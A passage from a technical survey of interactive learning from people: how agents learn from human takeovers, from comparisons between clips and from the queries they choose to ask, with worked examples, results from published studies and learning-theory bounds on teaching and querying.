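In this formula, $\kappa$ is the rate at which the person fails to stop an undesired action, $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which they drive badly, and $\psi$ is the share of steps on which they intervene. Bad driving counts only while the person is in control, but missed interventions count in full. At the 37% intervention rate in MetaDrive, an extra percentage point of missed interventions raises the limit almost three times as much as one of bad driving. Peng and colleagues list the person's constant attention among the assumptions of their method.

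Five college students with driving licences also rated the four takeover methods from 1 to 5. Proxy value propagation scored 4.8 both for doing what they intended and for how well the agent learned. IWR came second on both, with 4.0 and 3.7. On stress, where a higher score means a more relaxed teacher, proxy value propagation scored 4.7, IWR 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. With five people, the gap between 4.7 and 4.5 is meaningless, but HACO's low score probably reflects a real difference, because its agent picks actions partly at random and people reported that jittery agents were tiring to supervise. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to their own agent in CARLA, the person had to drive nearly twice as much and success dropped from 73% to 20%.

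None of the three rival methods with a human teacher let the agent ask for help, so the experiments show which way of learning from volunteered takeovers works best, but not whether the person should decide when to take over. Cai and colleagues address that question with their robot-gated method.

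## Learning by asking people to compare behaviours

A driver who may need to take over has to watch the whole drive, while someone who answers preference queries watches only the clips the system selects. This frees most of the person's time, but a choice between two clips gives very little information, so researchers have looked for ways to ask better questions and learn more from each answer.

### The preference-learning loop

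Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to deep neural networks, and much later work builds on their design. It starts with an untrained policy and an untrained reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent practises. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible.
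2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded practice and sends them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell".
3. The system fits the reward model to the answers, leaving out the "can't tell" ones, and the agent continues practising with the updated model.

Contractors answered 700 questions for most of the simulated robots and 5,500 for each Atari game. A typical question took them three to five seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, so 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips covered about half a percent of its experience. Five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

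The simulated robots performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Qbert, an agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human answers, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

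The method is most useful when nobody knows how to write a reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 questions themselves, which took less than an hour.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model assigns a number to every step. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the totals for the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

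$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the probability is $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

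$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \log \hat{P}(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all the answered pairs. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. If they chose the second, the values swap, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example with totals of 2 and 1, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.31. The second answer therefore pushes the model harder, towards higher rewards for the steps in the second clip and lower ones for the steps in the first.

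People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% prediction to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05 \approx 71\%$ and caps every prediction at 95%. Without this assumption, a single slip on an easy pair could badly distort the model.

TAMER had to estimate which action a late button press referred to. Comparisons avoid this problem because each judgement is linked to specific clips, but the system still has to infer which steps made one clip better. If the cup robot places a mug neatly and then bumps a saucer, a person who rejects that clip has not said why. The system can infer the reason only from other comparisons in which one of these events occurs without the other.

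Longer clips make this harder but give the person more context. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so there was little to gain from cutting clips down to single frames.

### Choosing what to ask

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, says an important limitation of the method is that each comparison provides little information. An answer with two options can provide at most one bit, and less if the system could already predict it, which is the motive for query selection.

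An obvious rule is to ask about pairs where the predicted preference is closest to 50%. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) tests this rule among others. But a prediction can be close to 50% either because the system has learned too little about what the person wants or because it has learned enough to predict that the person will find the clips equally good.

Christiano and colleagues' rule can tell these cases apart. They train three reward models on different random samples of the answers, generate ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, and keep the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. Suppose the three models give these probabilities that a person will prefer the first clip:

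| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance (disagreement) | 0.11 | 0 |
| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

The average prediction is the same for both pairs, but the three models' predictions differ for pair A and are all 50% for pair B. If the models start out equally credible and the person picks the first clip of pair A, Bayes' rule changes their credibility to 60%, 33% and 7%. The same answer on pair B leaves each model at 33%, so asking about pair B doesn't help identify which model is right.

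*Volume removal* is a rule that robotics researchers often use with simpler reward models. These models score a behaviour by a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from people, and the system keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. Each answer reduces the probability of weights that predicted the other answer. The rule picks the pair that removes the most probability even if the person gives the less informative answer:

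$$\max \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(1 \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(2 \mid w)]\right\}$$

$P(1 \mid w)$ is the probability that a person with weights $w$ picks the first option. If the three models in the table stand for three possible sets of weights, both pairs score 0.5, the highest possible score.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that two identical behaviours also get the highest volume removal score, although the answer would be useless. In their example, a robot trying to learn how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on more useful questions.

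They propose using *mutual information* instead, which is the amount that the answer is expected to reveal about the weights:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty about the answer, averaged over the possible weights. Both pairs have a first term of 1 bit. For pair A, the second term is $(0.47 + 1 + 0.47)/3 \approx 0.65$, which leaves 0.35 bits. For pair B, it is 1, which leaves 0 bits. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the system cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

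*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two rules, mutual information and volume removal, with simulated users and with people. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. The tasks included simulated driving and a real robot arm. Mutual information led to significantly faster learning in every case, and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. This is good evidence against volume removal, but it does not show that either rule beats random questions. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting questions by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

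Mutual information can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of each question, for example for the time it takes to answer, and end the session when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its value.

### Getting more from each answer

Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from each batch of the agent's experience and then discard it. This suits a changing reward model, because old predicted rewards soon go out of date, but it wastes a lot of experience. Lee and colleagues' system, PEBBLE, instead stores all of the agent's experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever new answers change the reward model.

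Say the cup robot once left a mug near the edge of a shelf, and the reward model scored this at 0.6. After a few more comparisons, the model scores it at −0.2. PEBBLE replaces the old score with the new one, so the agent can learn from the mistake without repeating it. A few new answers can therefore change what the agent learns from thousands of earlier steps.

PEBBLE also delays the first questions. An untrained robot mostly twitches at random, and a person can hardly say which of two twitches is better. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent explore alone first, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

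$$r = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ in memory, so the reward is high where the agent has rarely been. By the time a person sees any clips, the agent can produce more varied and coherent behaviour.

Even so, PEBBLE can need far more answers than people would want to give. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) put the number at 25,000 for learning to open a drawer, which would take nearly 28 hours at four seconds per answer. They train the reward model beforehand on comparisons from ten other tasks, such as opening windows, then adapt it to the new task. With simulated answers, their system learned almost all of six new tasks using a twentieth of the largest number of answers given to PEBBLE.

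Pre-training can give the reward model biases from old tasks that don't suit the new one. In one experiment with human answers, the robot could close a door just by slamming its arm into it, but the pre-trained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. PEBBLE didn't have this bias and made reasonable progress on the task, although it completely failed to learn to close a window.

### Questions that people can answer

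When Hejna and Sadigh replaced simulated teachers with people, they found that the clips their disagreement rule selected often looked identical. The reward models' predictions might differ greatly because of a slight difference in joint angles that no human would notice. Simulated teachers can compare such clips because they have access to the exact rewards. Hejna and Sadigh therefore added a "skip" option and chose more of the questions at random.

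Mutual information only partly solves this problem. Its second term measures how unsure a person should be according to the response model, usually Bradley-Terry, which doesn't account for eyesight or attention. If the clips' predicted total rewards are far apart, the question counts as easy even when the clips look the same.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, change the response model itself. They represent a person's ideal as a point $w$ in a space of possible items and assume that people prefer items closer to it. They also assume that people judge less reliably when items are far from their ideal. For two items $p$ and $q$, the probability of choosing $p$ is

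$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4 + \lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the ideal lies one unit to the right of the midpoint between two items. With $\sigma_0 = 0.3$ and the logistic function for $\Phi$, the model predicts:

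| Distance of each item from the midpoint | Chance that the person picks the closer item |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 71% |

The items in the first pair are too similar to judge reliably. The last pair has the opposite problem, and choosing between its items is like choosing between black and orange paint when you want a pale blue wall. Older models with constant noise don't account for this problem and favour items that are as far apart as possible.

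The Info-Synth method constructs a question instead of scoring a long list of candidates. It centres the two items to be compared on the current best guess of the person's ideal, places them along the direction in which that guess is least certain, and searches for the most informative distance between them. When the items must come from a fixed collection, such as existing texts, it then searches for the best available substitute.

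Nadagouda and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data, on one user's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and on tuning the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. On the robot, Info-Synth gave the lowest tracking error in every experiment, although scoring a list of candidates sometimes did about as well. On the summaries, the version for fixed collections was about as accurate as scoring all the candidates, and much faster. These tests measured accuracy and computing time, but not whether people find the questions easier, which was the reason for changing the response model.

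### Choosing when to ask

Active preference learning requires deciding when to query a person, as well as which behaviours to show them. Christiano and colleagues set the timing with a fixed schedule. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained agent. The rate of queries then fell during training, reaching half its initial level after two million steps.

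Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training can fail. When Christiano and colleagues tried this with simulated answers, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only from early play, so it could not correct behaviour that appeared later.

The person also has to wait while the computer chooses a good question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore generate ten questions at once. The ten highest-scoring questions would often be nearly identical, so one of their methods starts with the best 200, finds the two most similar, drops the less informative one and repeats this until ten remain.

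When a system asks questions in batches, it cannot use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose later ones. The person may therefore have to answer more questions in total, but they wait less and could be interrupted less often. Several people can also share a batch if the aim is to learn a group's preferences.

Some questions have to be asked while the system is acting. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) studies a simulated car that can ask its passenger to choose between two actions, such as changing lanes and slowing down. The system asks only when the *expected value of information*, which is how much an answer should improve the car's next decision, exceeds a threshold.

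For example, the car might come up behind a slow lorry when the passenger is equally likely to be in a hurry or relaxed. Overtaking is worth 10 to a hurried passenger and 2 to a relaxed one, while slowing down is worth 4 to a hurried passenger and 6 to a relaxed one. If the system doesn't ask, the car should overtake, for an average of 6. With a reliable answer, it gets 10 or 6 depending on the passenger, for an average of 8, so the question is worth 2. On an empty road, both kinds of passenger want the car to keep going. The system is just as uncertain about the passenger, but the question is worth nothing because the answer would not change what the car does.

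Myers and colleagues had 22 people try this system and two others. One asked when it was uncertain about the value of its best action, and the other asked at random times:

| Rule for when to ask | Questions | Repeats of the previous question | Deviation from preferred speed | "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
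| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| Random times | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

The system that weighed the value of an answer drove closer to people's preferred speed than the one using the uncertainty rule, and it asked slightly fewer questions. The uncertainty rule was a fairly weak baseline, since most of its questions repeated the one before. People's ratings of how well the car drove and adapted did not differ significantly between the two systems. The study also assumes that passengers answer immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in city traffic.

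An agent can also choose when to ask for evaluative feedback. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to reach around an obstacle, using "good" or "bad" verdicts read from a person's brain signals. The person wore a cap of electrodes, and the researchers used a classifier to detect the response that brains tend to produce when someone sees a mistake. The arm slowed down to get a verdict on moves it had low confidence in and sped through the rest.

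The robot's confidence in its prediction for an action depends on how much evidence it has that the action is good ($e_g$) or bad ($e_b$):

$$c = \frac{e_g + e_b}{e_g + e_b + 2}$$

One unit of evidence gives a confidence of 0.33, and eight units give 0.8, even if the eight split evenly between good and bad. The robot therefore stops asking about actions that it has good reason to consider borderline. Pairs A and B show the same distinction between having little evidence and having evenly balanced evidence.

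Wang and colleagues first used simulated verdicts that were right 60% or 70% of the time. When they had the robot ask about every move instead, with the same total number of verdicts, the performance of the policy it learned from feedback fell by 55% at 60% accuracy and by 43% at 70%. The robot had wasted verdicts on the approach to the obstacle, which it could already handle.

They then tested the full system with six people, and it worked for four. For the other two, the classifier was right only about 51% of the time. This human trial had no version that asked about every move, so the evidence that selective asking helps comes from the simulations. Even with selective asking, the person still has to watch the arm to give a verdict.

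### Aiming at what earlier teaching left out

Query selection targets gaps in what the system knows, so it can miss places where the system is confidently wrong. Suppose someone showing a robot how to carry coffee concentrates so hard on keeping the mug upright that they ignore how close it gets to other people. The robot may conclude that distance from people does not matter and then be unlikely to ask about it.

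Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to correct this before the first question. They build on an earlier method that looks for signs in the demonstrations that the teacher neglected a feature, and they use a language model to pick out features that are irrelevant to the task. The system then keeps what it learned about the weights of well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the weights of neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the ordinary mutual information rule picks questions about them.

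Merker and colleagues also tell the person what each question is for. For example, the system might say that it is uncertain about distance from people and ask the person to focus on that when comparing the two clips.

The simulations used two scenes in which a robot arm carried a utensil or a cup of coffee, and varied which one or two features the demonstrations neglected. Across 20 such cases, editing the beliefs increased the reward earned by the robot's chosen behaviours by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard query selection. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case where the demonstrations neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

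Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task with and without the edited beliefs, and with and without explanations. Each person answered ten questions for each of two neglected features under all four conditions, 80 in total. Editing the beliefs and adding explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload, but people did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations.

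The study leaves out two difficulties of real use. Merker and colleagues gave the system the correct list of neglected features, but in practice it might wrongly identify a feature as neglected and discard something the person had taught it well. They also told participants the robot's goals, so the experiment measured how well people could convey goals they had been given rather than their own preferences.

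Explanations can narrow people's attention too much. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined. Answers based only on the distance from people don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. One participant had the same problem and was unsure how much priority to give the feature that the robot had named.

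### What a query cannot reveal

Merker and colleagues' system can learn to account for a neglected feature only if that feature is already on its list. Suppose the cup robot scratches the worktop by dragging mugs across it, and its reward model has no feature for scratches. The system can't ask people about them, and if people reject clips because of the scratches, it will attribute their choices to something else, such as speed.

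A more flexible reward model would not help if the robot scratched the worktop equally in every clip. If a scratch should lower a clip's total by 3 points, both totals fall by 3, so their difference and the Bradley-Terry probability stay the same. The person can only say which clip is better, even if both are unacceptable.

Relying on disagreement between reward models has a similar weakness. If all three models wrongly give a 90% chance that people will prefer the faster clip, the variance is zero and the rule won't select the pair. Mixing in random questions gives the system some chance of finding the mistake, but it also uses up answers on pairs the system could already predict.

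Video clips also omit some information about an agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for forceful joint movements from their robot tasks because people could not see the forces in a video. They told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. Contractors could answer only left, right, tie or "can't tell", even if they noticed a problem that neither clip could settle. A person supervising a robot in a kitchen could instead point to a problem directly, such as scratches.

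## What learning theory says about good teachers and good questions

A person who points at a scratch on the worktop gives the robot an example it would not have known to ask about. Learning theory can quantify how much such choices help. Its basic measure is *label complexity*, the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. This number depends heavily on how the examples are chosen. They may be drawn at random, the learner may choose them and ask for the labels, or a teacher who already knows the answer may choose them, as in the best case of volunteered feedback.

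Theorists call a learner "passive" whether its examples are drawn at random or chosen by a teacher. Most theorems about active and passive learning compare queries with random draws, so they don't show that queries beat a person who chooses examples carefully.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose the cup robot has recorded 1,000 mug placements at different distances from the edge of a shelf. The teacher considers a placement bad if the mug is closer to the edge than some fixed distance. When the placements are sorted from nearest to farthest, the labels change once, from "bad" to "good", and the robot has to find where.

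If the labels arrive in random order, the robot can be sure of all 1,000 placements only after it has seen the labels for the two next to the boundary. This takes 667 labels on average. If an error rate of $\varepsilon$ is acceptable, the robot needs only roughly $1/\varepsilon$ labels, or about 100 for an error rate of 1%.

A robot that chooses its own questions can use binary search. It asks about the middle placement, discards the half that the answer settles, and repeats. There are 1,001 possible positions for the boundary, and ten answers can distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so ten labels are enough. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses this example to show that queries can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed. Binary search needs only one more label to halve the error, whereas random sampling needs twice as many labels.

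A teacher who knows the boundary between bad and good placements needs only two examples to teach it, the last bad placement and the first good one. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, compares this with learning from random examples, where the error after $n$ labels is about $1/n$, and learning from queries, where it is about $1/2^n$.

However, choosing the two labels can take the teacher a lot of work. A teacher who has "six centimetres" in mind can find the two placements quickly if the recordings are sorted by distance. But one who only recognises a bad placement on sight has to search for the boundary, and even the fastest method, binary search, takes about ten judgements to produce the two labels the robot receives.

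Binary search also needs correct answers, because one mistake sends it to the wrong half. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 75%, if the mistakes are independent, but takes up to 30 labels.

### Rare faults

Dasgupta also shows that the advantage of queries can disappear. Suppose the robot puts mugs around the rim of a round table, divided into 100 equal slices. Every position is good, except that one slice may be cracked. Each time the robot asks about a position and hears "good", it rules out only one slice. It may need 100 questions to check them all, and even if it knows there is a crack, it needs about 50 on average to find it. Random sampling would take about 100 draws on average, so choosing the questions mainly saves the robot from checking the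 same slice twice.

A teacher who knows about the crack can reveal it with one "bad" example. But if the table has no crack, even this teacher must give a "good" example from every slice before the robot can rule out all the possible faults. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, analyse a set of concepts with this structure and find that it is hard to teach only because it includes the concept in which everything is fine. Without that concept, one example is always enough. Volunteers can therefore be very efficient at reporting rare faults, but not at showing that there are none. Their silence would show that only if they had looked everywhere.

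Larger faults are much easier to find. If a fifth of the table is unsuitable, about five random questions will hit the bad region, and binary search can then find its two edges. A learner needs about $1/s$ labels to find a region that covers a share $s$ of the cases, plus about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to locate its edges. The $1/s$ term does not grow as the learner aims for higher accuracy. In *The true sample complexity of active learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) therefore warn against reading too much into negative results like Dasgupta's. They prove that queries help in many of these cases in the limit, often exponentially. But the benefit may appear only after far more questions than a person is willing to answer.

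### A rule with six features

Cakmak and Thomaz compare random examples, queries and good teaching on a richer problem. Each object has a top and a bottom piece, and each piece has a shape, a colour and a size. These six features have two values each, so there are $2^6 = 64$ objects. The learner has to find a *conjunction*, a rule that requires particular values for some features and ignores the rest. For example, HOUSE requires a pink triangle on top of a square and ignores the other three features. For each feature, a rule can require either value or ignore the feature, so there are $3^6 = 729$ possible rules.

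For random examples, a standard formula gives the number that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(n \ln 3 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With $n = 6$ features, 10% error and 95% confidence, this is $10 \times (6.59 + 3.00) \approx 96$. The formula is conservative because it must hold for any distribution of examples. The result is larger than the number of different objects, although random draws can repeat an object.

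A learner that asks "is this object an example?" needs at least 10 queries to identify the rule exactly, because each answer at best halves the 729 possible rules. It needs at most 64, because there are only 64 objects. It could need close to 64 if the rule requires all six features, since only one object then fits and the learner may hear "no" dozens of times before finding it.

An optimal teacher needs at most seven examples for any of these rules, and only five for HOUSE:

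1. The teacher shows a house. Each feature is now either required at the value shown or irrelevant, which leaves 64 rules.
2. The teacher shows another house with all three irrelevant features changed. This leaves 8 rules.
3. The teacher shows three objects that are not houses, each differing from a house in one relevant feature. These reduce the number of rules to 4, then 2, then 1.

If the teacher gives only the first example, the learner can find the rule with six queries by changing one feature at a time. It can't safely change several at once, because a "no" would not show which of them mattered. The teacher knows which features are irrelevant, and so can change several of those at once.

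So the teacher's knowledge is valuable mainly in the first two examples. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that after those, an active learner would choose the same remaining examples as the optimal teacher, or equivalent ones. The best arrangement for this problem could therefore be for a person to volunteer two well-chosen examples and then answer three questions. Cakmak and Thomaz also tried this arrangement with people.

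### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns define a *teaching sequence* for a concept as a list of labelled examples that fits this concept and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of a class $C$ is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the concept that is hardest to teach:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $T(c)$ is the set of teaching sequences for the concept $c$, and $|\tau|$ is the number of examples in the sequence $\tau$. The teaching dimension is 2 for the threshold, 7 for conjunctions of six features and 100 for the table that may have a crack.

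No active learner can be sure of identifying every concept with fewer labels than the best teacher would need. If a learner is certain of the concept after asking some questions, those questions and the person's replies must have ruled out every other concept, so together they form a teaching sequence. A teacher could have shown the same examples without waiting for the questions, and might have known a shorter sequence.

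The argument assumes that the teacher and the learner use the same kind of feedback, and the result can change if the learner may ask for comparisons. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) study points on a plane, separated into good and bad by a straight line. If the points lie on a circle, a line can separate any single point from the rest, so when all of them are good, even a perfect teacher who can only label points good or bad has to label every one.

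Kane and colleagues let the learner also ask which of two points is better. In each round, it requests labels for 30 random points and then uses up to 30 comparisons to find the good point and the bad point closest to the line. From these, it can infer the labels of many other points by simple geometry. Each round has at least a one-half probability of settling half of the remaining points. For a million points, the learner needs at most about 2,400 queries on average, while the perfect teacher on the circle would need a million labels.

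This is a strong theoretical argument for comparisons, but not for having the learner request them, since a teacher could volunteer them too. Kane and colleagues also assume error-free answers, and they show that with three or more features, the number of queries needed in the worst case is again proportional to the number of points. Comparisons regain their advantage under extra assumptions, such as a wide enough gap between the good and bad points.

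### What the teacher has to know

When the feedback consists of verdicts, volunteered feedback at its best can in theory outperform queried feedback. This requires a person who knows the concept and what the learner still lacks, and who chooses examples well. Cakmak and Thomaz found that people without instructions taught much better than random selection of examples would, but not optimally.

Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the shortest sequence of examples that teaches a concept is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every class of concepts.

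Teachers also find it hard to know what the learner lacks. In the threshold example, two placements are enough only because the robot already assumes that distance from the edge is what matters. If it is also considering the colour of the mugs, two may not be enough. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a teacher who does not know which concepts the learner is considering, and does not interact with it, can do no better than give random examples. It also shows that a teacher who does interact with the learner can efficiently find a set of examples close to the best possible.

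Teacher and learner can interact in several ways. In *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu and colleagues, 2018), the teacher gives the learner exams to estimate what it has learned. Kumar, Chen and Singla study a learner that proposes a complete rule, which the teacher either confirms or refutes with the most helpful counterexample. Watching a robot work can serve a similar purpose. If the robot puts a mug two centimetres from the edge, the teacher learns something about its current rule and can provide a counterexample by saying "bad" at that moment. Feedback given during the behaviour has this advantage over labels prepared in advance.

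### A guarantee for reinforcement learning

Querying is harder in reinforcement learning, because the agent has to reach a situation before it can ask about it. Kong and Yang, in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, deal with this by separating exploration from questions:

1. The agent explores without any reward, favouring actions it has rarely tried, and stores what happens.
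2. The system looks for the stored action on which two plausible models of the person's answers could differ most. It adds this action to a list and repeats the search until the list is long enough.
3. The person labels everything on the list "good" or "bad" in one batch.
4. The system fits a model to the answers and treats an action as good if the predicted chance of a "good" is above 50%. It then works out a policy from the stored experience, without further practice.

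With high probability, the policy is nearly optimal, and the number of questions is at most about

$$\frac{H \cdot \dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\dim$ measures the complexity of the model of the person's answers (about the number of features if the model is linear). The person must answer every question correctly with a probability of more than $\frac{1}{2} + \Delta$. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a $\Delta$ of about 0.3, and someone who is right 60% of the time has about 0.1, so the second person may have to answer nine times as many questions.

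The bound doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be. Rewards in this setting are either good or bad, so once the system has classified the actions correctly, it has the exact rewards. Improving the policy further takes more practice but no more labels. In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's method needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 for passive learning.

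The proof assumes that the designers' chosen family of models includes the person's true pattern of answers, and that the environment is either small enough to list in a table or has a particular linear structure. It also assumes that the person is right more often than not about every action, which is doubtful for real teachers. Someone who always misjudges distances on the top shelf will be wrong about those placements however often the robot asks. Because the person gives verdicts rather than preferences, the guarantee supports querying in general but not preference queries in particular.

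### Newer bounds for preference queries

The number of comparisons a system needs depends largely on how close the options are in reward. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari et al., 2023) studies one-step decisions, in which a learner picks two actions and decides whether to ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) improves on that paper's bound with an algorithm that needs about $d^2/g^2$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features and $g$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best action and any other. This number does not grow with the number of decisions the learner makes.

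If the gap can be arbitrarily small, there is no such limit. In the worst case, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of decisions for the learner's average loss per decision to shrink at the usual rate.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for comparisons of whole attempts at a task. Their method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about

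$$\frac{\kappa d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. Accuracy matters here because rewards can take any value, and not just "good" or "bad". The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little an answer reveals when one option is much better than the other. If total rewards can differ by up to 5 points in the Bradley-Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 150.

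A second version of the method collects many pairs of attempts before making any queries, then queries the most informative ones. This selection does not reduce the number of queries in the worst case, but in a simulated pole-balancing task, this version needed far fewer comparisons than the versions without selection.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, address the selection rule itself. Their learner has a fixed set of paired responses and must predict which one people prefer in every pair. Common rules ask about the pair with the widest confidence interval for the difference in reward. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes questions, because a wide interval that lies entirely above zero already shows which response is better. Their greedy rule instead picks the pair for which

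$$\text{half the width of the interval} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

is largest, which is the interval that has to shrink most before it excludes zero.

In one worked example with $d$ unrelated pairs, all the differences are 1 except for one near-tie of size $\varepsilon$. The usual rule needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. The greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a near-tie of 0.1, the usual rule needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

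About half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent, but one person who sees the same pair 100 times will probably repeat their first answer. To get independent answers, the system would need many different people, and it would spend much of their time on a choice that hardly affects the reward.

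### Labels, watching and interruptions

All these results count labels but not the time the teacher spends watching, and including that time can reverse the ranking. In the threshold example, a teacher who has to watch all 1,000 placements to find the two useful ones needs an hour and 40 minutes at six seconds per placement, while answering the robot's ten questions takes less than a minute.

The bounds also don't account for interruptions and waiting. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a system can rank $K$ items with about $K \log K$ well-chosen comparisons, or roughly 86 out of 190 possible pairs for 20 items. But each choice depends on earlier answers, so the system needs immediate, reliable answers.

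The threshold example shows how many extra labels batches of questions need, and how many interruptions they save. A robot that asks three questions at a time can divide the remaining placements into four parts with each batch, instead of two with each single question. The last column uses Hoque and colleagues' formula for burden, and assumes that each interruption costs 10 time steps and each label costs one:

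| Questions per batch | Interruptions | Total labels | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Binary search with single questions needs the fewest labels, but batches of three impose the smallest burden in this table. Single questions would be best if interruptions added nothing to the burden, and batches of 31 would be best if each interruption added 100 steps.

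## Experiments with simulated teachers

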